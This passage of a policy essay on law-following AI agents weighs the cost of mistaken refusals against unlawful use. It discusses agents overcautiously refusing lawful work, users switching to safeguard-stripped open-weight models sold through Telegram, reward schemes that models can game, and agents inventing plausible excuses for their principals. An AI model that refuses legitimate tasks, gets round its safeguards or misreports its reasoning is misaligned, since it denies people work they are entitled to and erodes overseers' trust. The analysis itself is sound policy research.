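On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department that night. Anthropic sued the following month.

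The dispute is evidence that a large customer will leave over a supplier's limits, but these limits went beyond the law. The department was asking for lawful use, which is the only kind that a law-following agent allows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law was inadequate because the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. An agent that followed only the law might have analysed those records. The dispute is therefore stronger evidence against value alignment, in which a company chooses the limits, than against law-following AI.

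The customer accepted the law as a limit, at least on paper, which might encourage supporters of law-following AI. But a contract that allows "all lawful purposes" usually leaves the customer's own lawyers to decide what is lawful. An agent that read the statute for itself and declined an order would be much less welcome. A department that wouldn't let a supplier rule out two uses in advance might not let the supplier's software rule out others case by case.

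The dispute was also about contract terms rather than tasks that Claude had refused. It isn't clear that the new supplier, OpenAI, was much less constrained. OpenAI said its own agreement kept its models from being used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, though it tied those limits more closely to existing law and policy.

Limits can attract some users as well as repel others. The switch away from Anthropic's products was announced quickly, but the president gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps that weekend, apparently because of the publicity.

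### Businesses that carry the liability

One reply to the displacement argument is that most businesses don't want an agent that breaks the law. A bank whose agent forges a customer's consent may have to pay for it, so the bank has good reason to buy an agent that won't. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that AI companies already train their models to avoid actions that could expose them or their customers to unnecessary liability. They suggest that the law could treat deploying an AI henchman as negligent in itself, so that whoever deployed it would have to pay for the injuries it caused.

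Running a model privately doesn't remove this liability, and may add to it. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, organisations that run the model themselves have to manage access, keep logs, monitor it and enforce their own policies. If something went wrong, a bank running its own model couldn't point to a supplier's safeguards. A respectable business would therefore need a strong reason to switch, such as an emergency that its usual supplier wouldn't help with.

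Liability is less of a deterrent to businesses that don't expect to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that detecting what a deployed agent has done may be difficult, and that companies can arrange to have too few assets to be worth suing. A debt collector could run a modified model on its own computer, use it to threaten people illegally, and close down when it is sued. A company based abroad may be out of reach of lawsuits. So liability mainly discourages the use of unconstrained models by businesses like banks, which were unlikely to order a crime anyway.

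It also does little about mistaken refusals. The bank wants an agent that refuses to forge signatures but still sends its ordinary letters. If the agent keeps refusing to send letters that the bank's lawyers have approved, the bank will look for another that is equally lawful but makes fewer of these mistakes. The bank would then be using a better law-following system, which is healthy competition rather than displacement.

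### The trouble of switching

Many people who would break the law if it were easy won't go to much trouble to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about open-weight models, predicting that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though it still lists highly motivated wrongdoers as a concern. A tenant who wants false payslips might give up after one refusal, especially if the agent reminds him that forging a payslip is fraud.

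Suppose that 80 of the 100 would-be wrongdoers are casual and 20 are determined. After a refusal, 40% of the casual ones and 95% of the determined ones succeed elsewhere. The agent then prevents 49 offences, 48 by casual wrongdoers and one by a determined one, compared with 40 in the first example. If each determined wrongdoer does ten times as much harm as a casual one, the agent has prevented 49% of the offences but only about 21% of the harm (58 of 280 units).

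Modified models are also getting easier to use. The tenant doesn't need to modify one himself, because other people have already published thousands. He may not even need to install one. 10a Labs found 110 applications that let people with no technical skill use a modified model by messaging it through Telegram. Most people don't know about these services, but if ordinary agents refused them every week, they could soon hear about one from a friend.

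This gives the developer another reason to avoid mistaken refusals. A café owner who installs a second system after one such refusal will still have it on her phone when she is tempted to hide some income from the tax office. If the first system correctly refuses to help her do that, she can switch to the second without any effort.

### A rule for every provider

If every provider had to make its agents follow the law, a refused user could not legally turn to a provider of unconstrained agents. O'Keefe and colleagues list duties that legislators could impose on people who develop, deploy, use or possess AI agents. One of their sample rules would prohibit knowingly possessing an agent that isn't law-following, with exceptions. Another would require a regulator's approval before release. They warn that badly designed approval rules could seriously restrict innovation and personal liberty, and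 that strict limits on possession could also create dangers.

Such rules would work best against companies that sell access to agents over the internet. A government can find these companies, fine them and order them to change their products. It could also order websites to take down modified models, which would deter casual users, but it couldn't recall copies already on people's computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable and irreversible, and recommends that society become more resilient to the risks.

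Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, agrees with intelligence agencies that it is too late to keep AI from being used in computer attacks, because freely available models are already extremely useful for some of this work. That is a good argument against relying on refusals alone, but a less convincing one for having none, since an attacker may still prefer a model four months ahead of the free ones. If new open-weight releases stopped, the copies people already have would fall further behind every year.

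Stopping the release of open-weight models would take cooperation between countries, and the United States has not yet tried to stop it even at home. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An American rule that bound only closed models would push refused users towards open ones.

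Developers abroad sometimes restrict their models even when no American rule requires it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Z.ai had reason for caution, since by its own figures the model beat leading American ones on a test of finding known security flaws. But by October, Epoch AI was listing GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model for cyber tasks, so the restriction gave defenders a couple of extra months at most.

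O'Keefe and colleagues also consider controlling the hardware. Advanced AI runs on specialised chips that few companies make, and designers might build chips that run only agents certified as law-following. This could constrain private and foreign users whom fines wouldn't reach, but not if they used chips they already own, and small models can run on an ordinary laptop. It would therefore do more to prevent the largest attacks than to prevent forged payslips.

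A rule that actually bound everyone would make mistaken refusals harm users more. In the first example, 2,000 people stopped using a clumsy agent and went elsewhere. Under such a rule, they would have to do the work themselves or give it up, and the developer would lose no customers by leaving the agent's mistakes uncorrected.

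## Ways to keep the constraint and lose less

Legislators and developers can reduce mistaken refusals without giving up the constraint. They could require agents to follow fewer laws, have them do something more useful than refuse, check who the user is, make compliance easier, or change other laws that affect agents. Each approach also allows some unlawful conduct.

### Fewer laws and fewer settings

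O'Keefe and colleagues end the 2025 article with the questions that anyone designing a "minimally viable" policy would have to answer. The phrase comes from software companies, which often release a basic product early and improve it later. A minimally viable policy would prevent some of the worst lawbreaking by agents without stopping people from experimenting with them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect it to have many flaws, which courts and legislatures would repair in the usual way.

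Two of the questions Kolt and colleagues ask bear directly on refusals: which laws agents should have to follow, and in which settings. They sort the candidate laws by subject, so a designer could require agents to follow criminal and constitutional law but not contract, tort or property law.

That choice would recover several lost uses. An agent could buy the water filter and could probably reprint the four paragraphs in the trade association's newsletter, though it would still turn away the Denver cannabis shop. But the choice would also allow some serious civil wrongs. For example, a landlord's agent could send 2,000 tenants notices to leave with an unlawfully short deadline. In many places that is not a crime, but some of the tenants would move out. Legislators could avoid both problems by listing particular statutes instead of whole subjects, though they would have to argue over every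 entry.

Applying the constraint only in certain settings recovers more of what is lost. If only AI agents used by the government had to follow the law, shoppers, cafés and freelance programmers would lose nothing. But then no one would have had a duty to build refusal into the agent that extorted $90,000 from a sixteen-year-old. The gang behind it would still be guilty of a crime, but the police might not find it.

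Even a rule that applies only to government can delay the use of helpful agents. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest testing each agent before a department deploys it and requiring a minimum score. Suppose an agency takes four months to decide a disability claim and an agent could do it in two days. If the test takes a year to design, a year's worth of claimants wait months longer than necessary. O'Keefe and colleagues are optimistic that legislators can avoid such delays but leave the method to future work. One option is to test by function, letting an agent approve claims immediately but not reject them until it has passed.

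### A small breach repeated by millions of agents

O'Keefe and colleagues separate important laws from unimportant ones by contrasting murder with jaywalking. This distinction is harder to make for agents, because a breach that is harmless when a few people commit it can do real damage when every agent does.

Suppose a park's by-laws allow each household one booking for a holiday weekend. The park has 1,000 pitches, and 800 households want one. If eight households also book a spare, the park takes 808 bookings and all 800 can still camp. If agents book a spare for all 800, the first 500 households take every pitch and the other 300 get none.

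A breach doesn't become serious just because it happens many times. If each breach does $1 of harm and saves the user $5, a million breaches do $1 million of harm and save $5 million, so the ratio of benefit to harm stays the same. The park is different because each spare booking does more harm when other households make them too. The same is true of hospital appointments, public consultations and anything else people have to share. It may also be true where an owner tolerates a breach because it is rare. A studio that ignores a few hundred fan websites might sue if agents built a million. By contrast, a robotaxi that drives at 68 in a 65 zone changes little, since so many motorists already do it.

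A designer deciding whether to leave a minor law off the list should ask what would happen if every copy of the agent broke it. The answer may change as agents spread. A developer that runs its agents on its own servers can count the breaches and restore the law to the list, but nobody can do this for an open-weight model that people run privately.

### Warnings, lawful routes and lawyers

An agent in doubt can ask for a missing fact, which is often far more useful than either obeying or refusing. It can also warn the user and go ahead, which makes sense when the user bears most of the risk, as the shopper does. A warning does much less good when somebody else would be harmed, because a tenant who wants forged payslips will simply click "continue".

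Sometimes the agent can reach the same goal lawfully. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a hypothetical start-up whose founder gives the early work to three agents. One copies material from websites, perhaps in breach of their terms. Another takes ideas for a prototype from patents that may still be in force. The third writes forecasts for investors that may be optimistic enough to count as fraud. Kolt points out that the first agent could buy the data and the second could negotiate a licence. The third could presumably publish its assumptions and lower its figures.

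These alternatives let the agent do the task, but sometimes the result is worth less. The data may cost more than the start-up has, the patent owner may refuse to license a competitor, and honest forecasts may not attract investors. Losing that investment shouldn't count against the constraint, since the investors would otherwise have borne the loss.

Referring the user to a lawyer is usually the most expensive option. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), Frazier estimates that outside lawyers may charge around $5,000 to update a privacy policy, while a typical start-up spends about $55,000 a month on everything. A start-up might pay that legal fee once a year, but if its agent recommended a lawyer every week, the company would ignore the advice or get another agent.

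In the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that designers might teach agents to calm the situation with some empathy when a user asks them to break the law. They note that people find legal AI systems that use empathetic language more helpful and trustworthy. An empathetic refusal may keep an angry customer from leaving, but the user's lawful task still doesn't get done if the agent was wrong to refuse.

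### Safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a new method OpenAI used to train GPT-5 to handle doubtful requests. OpenAI's earlier models learned to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. The new method focuses on whether the answer itself would be safe.

The model first learns from examples to choose among three responses. It answers directly if the request is harmless. If the details could be dangerous, it gives general guidance. If even general guidance would break OpenAI's rules, it refuses, gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives.

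The model then practises on sensitive requests. Automated graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked account that may not be his own. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of the provider's official recovery process might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.7, so the model learns to prefer it. But a full answer with a safety score of 0.8 would earn 0.8, so the method can favour a mild breach of the rules if the answer is useful enough.

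OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. The new version was safer when the user's purpose was unclear and about as safe otherwise, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal acts. Human reviewers compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the old one 30%, and rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old one's.

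These results are encouraging, but they overstate how much lawful work the method recovers. In the automated grading, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale, and only slightly on harmless ones. On that scale, a bare refusal gets the lowest mark and safety advice gets a higher one, so a model can gain a point by giving a fraudster safety advice instead of a bare refusal.

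The method can also take away help that older models gave. One prompt was a request for the exact electrical specifications for setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. OpenAI's older model o3 supplied them, but refused when the same request was worded a little more suspiciously. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the wording was neutral, and instead offered a checklist of questions for the supplier. This is more consistent and probably safer, but a licensed firework technician would have got more help from o3.

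Other developers and researchers have moved in the same direction. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had reported that it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer answers that were both helpful and within its rules. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes later work, including SafeSteer, which steers a model towards safe content by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. *ALTSTEER*'s own method doesn't change whether the model refuses, but makes the refusal more informative. If the agent had confused the café owner's street with another, it would still refuse to help her get her tables, but she could see the mistake and correct it.

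### Actions that can't be half done

OpenAI tested safe completions on written answers, where a model can give a safer, vaguer response, such as a general description of car thieves' methods. Many of an agent's actions, such as making a bank transfer, have no such alternative.

Stopping halfway can be worse than finishing or never starting. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its payroll to a new provider abroad. The agent cancels the old service, then stops because it notices that sending employees' data to the new one may be unlawful. As a result, the employees don't get paid on time. The agent should have looked for legal problems before it took a step it couldn't undo.

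An agent can also do all the preparation and leave the last step to the user. For example, it can fill in a planning application and let the homeowner submit it, which saves her most of the work and leaves the decision to the person responsible for it. This suits cases like the water filter, where the doubtful part is the agent's own use of the account. But it is a poor safeguard against fraud, since a user can easily send a false insurance claim once the agent has written it and attached invented receipts.

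### Checking who the user is

Some requests, like those from the student network defenders, are doubtful only because the agent doesn't know who is asking. Developers can address this by verifying users and making the agent less likely to refuse those they trust.

OpenAI started such a scheme for computer security in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and added stricter levels in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Anthropic was more restrictive at the time, giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, which it considered too dangerous to release widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

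OpenAI's scheme, now called Daybreak, has a level called Blue for defensive work and one called Red for attacking systems with permission. At the Blue level, OpenAI reduces refusals on several general models for tasks such as analysing malicious software and responding to incidents, but its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards. Organisations at the Red level can also use specialised security models and a less restricted Astra for work such as testing whether they can break into a client's network. Red access requires a separate approval and stronger checks.

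Hugging Face was responding to an incident when commercial models refused to help it. A company with Blue access might therefore avoid the same trouble, if it had applied before the attack. A dental practice that discovers on a Saturday night that criminals have locked its records probably won't have applied. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, an earlier version of the terms, warned that approval was not automatic. Under what look like later terms, OpenAI also considers how far an applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That favours a security company over a student, a hobbyist or a small charity that only wants to protect itself.

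Verification can make an agent more likely to refuse legitimate users who aren't verified. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help analysing attack software, and 20 of them are attackers. If the checks pass 90% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers, 882 defenders and two attackers are verified. Only about 0.2% of the verified users are attackers, so the agent can help them freely. But the unverified group contains 98 defenders and 18 attackers, so the chance that an unverified person is an attacker rises from 2% to about 16%. An agent that refuses when this chance exceeds 10% would have helped the student without verification, but now has reason to refuse her.

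The two attackers who got through are examples of the misuse this approach permits. They may have stolen an account, or they may be real security staff who attack a former employer outside work. An identity check establishes who someone is, and perhaps what job they do, but not what they will do with the answer.

The approach also works only when the doubt is about the user. It could extend to pharmacists asking about dangerous doses or lawyers asking about fraud. It wouldn't help the dentist, whose licence doesn't show that his patients agreed to receive messages, or the trade association, whose identity doesn't affect whether its reprint is fair use.

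### Making compliance cheaper

Agents may also make the law easier to follow. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that as AI improves, it will do much of the work that regulations require, at little cost. They focus mainly on regulations on AI companies, but the argument applies to other businesses. California estimated that companies would spend about $55 billion on initial compliance with its 2018 privacy law. They also cite an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks.

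They expect agents to watch for changes in the law, translate them into company procedures, file reports, train staff and write to regulators. Agents can't stand guard at a data centre or shorten a waiting period that a statute fixes at six months. They also can't remove opportunity costs. In an accompanying article in Lawfare, the same pair point out that regulation may still move a company's resources away from their most productive use. For example, if the council forbids the café owner's tables, an agent can tell her so for a few cents, but she still loses the $100.

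O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a provision that would delay some regulations until AI can make compliance cheap. Their example is a bill that would fine people for exporting AI models without authorisation if the models make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. It would come into force one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a generally available tool could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each. The tool would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. They acknowledge that the law may come too late, because the danger could arrive before the tool does.

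A legislature could set a similar trigger for a duty to build law-following agents, so that nobody had to use one until it refused few lawful tasks. Even an agent that misjudged only 1% of lawful tasks and 1% of unlawful ones would be wrong in half of its refusals if 1% of its tasks were unlawful. But it would refuse only one lawful task in 100, which users would probably accept if they could easily appeal.

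Cheap compliance helps most when the law has a clear answer that is tedious to find. An agent could answer the homeowner's question about her fence, keep track of the date on which hemp drinks become illegal, and work out which states' laws govern the furniture dealer's call. Cheap compliance helps much less when the law is indeterminate. An agent can read every fair-use decision in a minute and still not know how a judge will rule on the newsletter. A legislature couldn't apply the 1% standard to such cases, because there are no agreed answers to score the agent against.

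Quick, cheap licensing can let an agent avoid the question of whether a use is legal. If an agent can negotiate a licence to reprint four paragraphs in ten minutes for $20, it hardly matters whether the reprint would have been fair use. However, paying whenever the law is unclear gives owners money they may not be entitled to and gives courts fewer chances to settle the question.

### Safe harbours and advance rulings

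A safe harbour protects people from liability if they take specified precautions. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest one for companies that properly use an approved AI compliance tool. Officials might inspect those companies less often, or courts might presume that they had obeyed the law unless someone proved otherwise. For stronger protection, a statute could treat proper use as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence lawsuits. A company that gave the tool false or incomplete information would lose the protection.

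A statute that set an exact level of acceptable risk would address overcaution that comes from not knowing where a court will draw the line. If the statute set the acceptable risk of fire at 4%, a railway at that level would gain nothing by reducing the risk to 3%, since it would already owe nothing.

The statute's protection for an agent's developer has to depend on what the agent did. A fully liable developer wants the café owner's agent to refuse at a 0.1% chance of illegality, while a developer who was excused in every case would want the agent never to refuse. If the statute excused the developer only when the agent consulted the approved tool and followed the result, the agent would refuse at the tool's threshold instead of the developer's.

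Any unlawful conduct the tool misses would go through, and under the most generous version the victims couldn't recover their losses through a negligence suit. Companies might also learn to satisfy the tool instead of the law. When Rozenshtein raised this objection, Frazier replied that automated compliance would offer companies no special reward, so they would have little reason to change their behaviour. But he and O'Keefe propose fewer inspections and a presumption of innocence in court, which are both rewards. Their paper gives a better answer, that such tools should be hard to manipulate and that regulators should first confirm that they work.

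Users could also ask the authorities before acting. American taxpayers can already request a private letter ruling on a planned transaction, but the standard fee is tens of thousands of dollars and an answer takes months. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine a company's agent asking a regulator's AI system instead and getting guidance almost immediately. To remove one reason businesses hesitate to ask, the regulator could design the system so that no official would read the company's information unless a dispute made it relevant.

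Such a service would suit the café owner, since the council that answers her would also be the one to fine her. It would help the shopper less, because no regulator can promise that Amazon won't sue. The regulator may also be as cautious as a developer, because officials get blamed when something they approved goes wrong and seldom hear about what they needlessly prevented. A mistaken approval could also do more harm than a clerk's mistake, since thousands of agents might rely on it before anyone noticed.

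### Judging an agent by its good faith

Perhaps the law should judge an agent by its good faith rather than by whether it guessed right. O'Keefe and colleagues want a way to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation of the law or inventing an excuse. Courts could then treat honest mistakes leniently, as American tax law does when a taxpayer has a reasonable basis for a claim and discloses it. Under such a rule, an agent could reprint the four paragraphs and keep a record of its reasons, and if a court disagreed, its developer would be liable for little more than the ordinary cost of a licence.

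An agent that has learned to please its principal may produce plausible reasons for whatever the principal wants. Reversing the parties would test for this. If the agent concludes that its principal may reprint a rival's report, but that the rival may not reprint the principal's, its reasons are probably an excuse. The test would catch bias toward the principal, but not an agent that is too lenient with everyone.

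Courts could also ask whether the agent acted reasonably, a standard they already apply to people. In the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues discuss research comparing how people and language models judge carelessness. Jurors care more about whether a precaution is common than about its cost and effectiveness, and the models show the same tendency. An agent with this tendency would overlook many of the breaches that people overlook, and so refuse less. But it would also follow bad customs, and agents would set the customs themselves once they did most of the work in a trade.

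The report mentions a proposal that avoids this by counting injuries. An AI system would be judged unreasonable if it caused injury more often than all the people and AI systems that do the same thing, taken together. These figures exist for driving, but nobody tracks how often newsletters infringe copyright. The standard also gets stricter as agents improve, so a developer whose agent is safer than any human could still be liable because its competitors' agents are even safer. This would push developers back towards caution.

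Another proposal would hold the developer to a lower standard of care the more reasonably its agent behaved. That would give developers a reason to build agents that weigh requests properly, but someone would still have to define reasonable behaviour.

### Voidable contracts and certified agents

The 2025 article also proposes measures that discourage unlawful agents without making lawful ones refuse more often. Courts already let a person cancel a contract that the other side obtained by fraud, and O'Keefe and colleagues would extend this to a disadvantageous contract that an AI henchman induced a person to sign. They would also let a court set aside a government order that came substantially from such an agent.

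Letting people cancel contracts made by a "henchman", an agent that would break the law for its user, removes the profit from some lawbreaking. It does little harm to honest users, provided that people can't use it to escape ordinary bad bargains. Suppose a furniture dealer's agent agrees to buy 200 chairs at $90 each, and the market price then rises to $120. The supplier could make $6,000 more by cancelling the sale and selling the chairs to someone else, so it has a reason to claim that the agent was a henchman. A court could limit such claims by requiring proof that the agent did something unlawful to get the deal. The measure does nothing about crimes that involve no contract worth cancelling, such as theft, or extortion where the victim has already paid.

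The article also suggests that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that can't be verified to follow the law. Each agent would carry a digital identity showing that it had met a minimum standard in tests. If the planning office and the tax office accepted only certified agents, most businesses would want one, so fewer would switch to unconstrained systems. But a certified agent could submit a tax return that an unconstrained one had falsified, and a tenant could still send forged payslips to a private landlord. Small developers and people who run their own open-weight models might not be able to afford certification, even if their agents behaved well.

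If the test contained only unlawful requests, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score, and developers who needed the certificate would train their agents to refuse more. To prevent this, the certifying body would have to include lawful requests that look suspicious and fail agents that refuse too many of them. Under the article's milder proposal, developers would publish how reliably their agents follow the law. They should also publish how much lawful work each agent refuses, so that buyers can compare agents on both.
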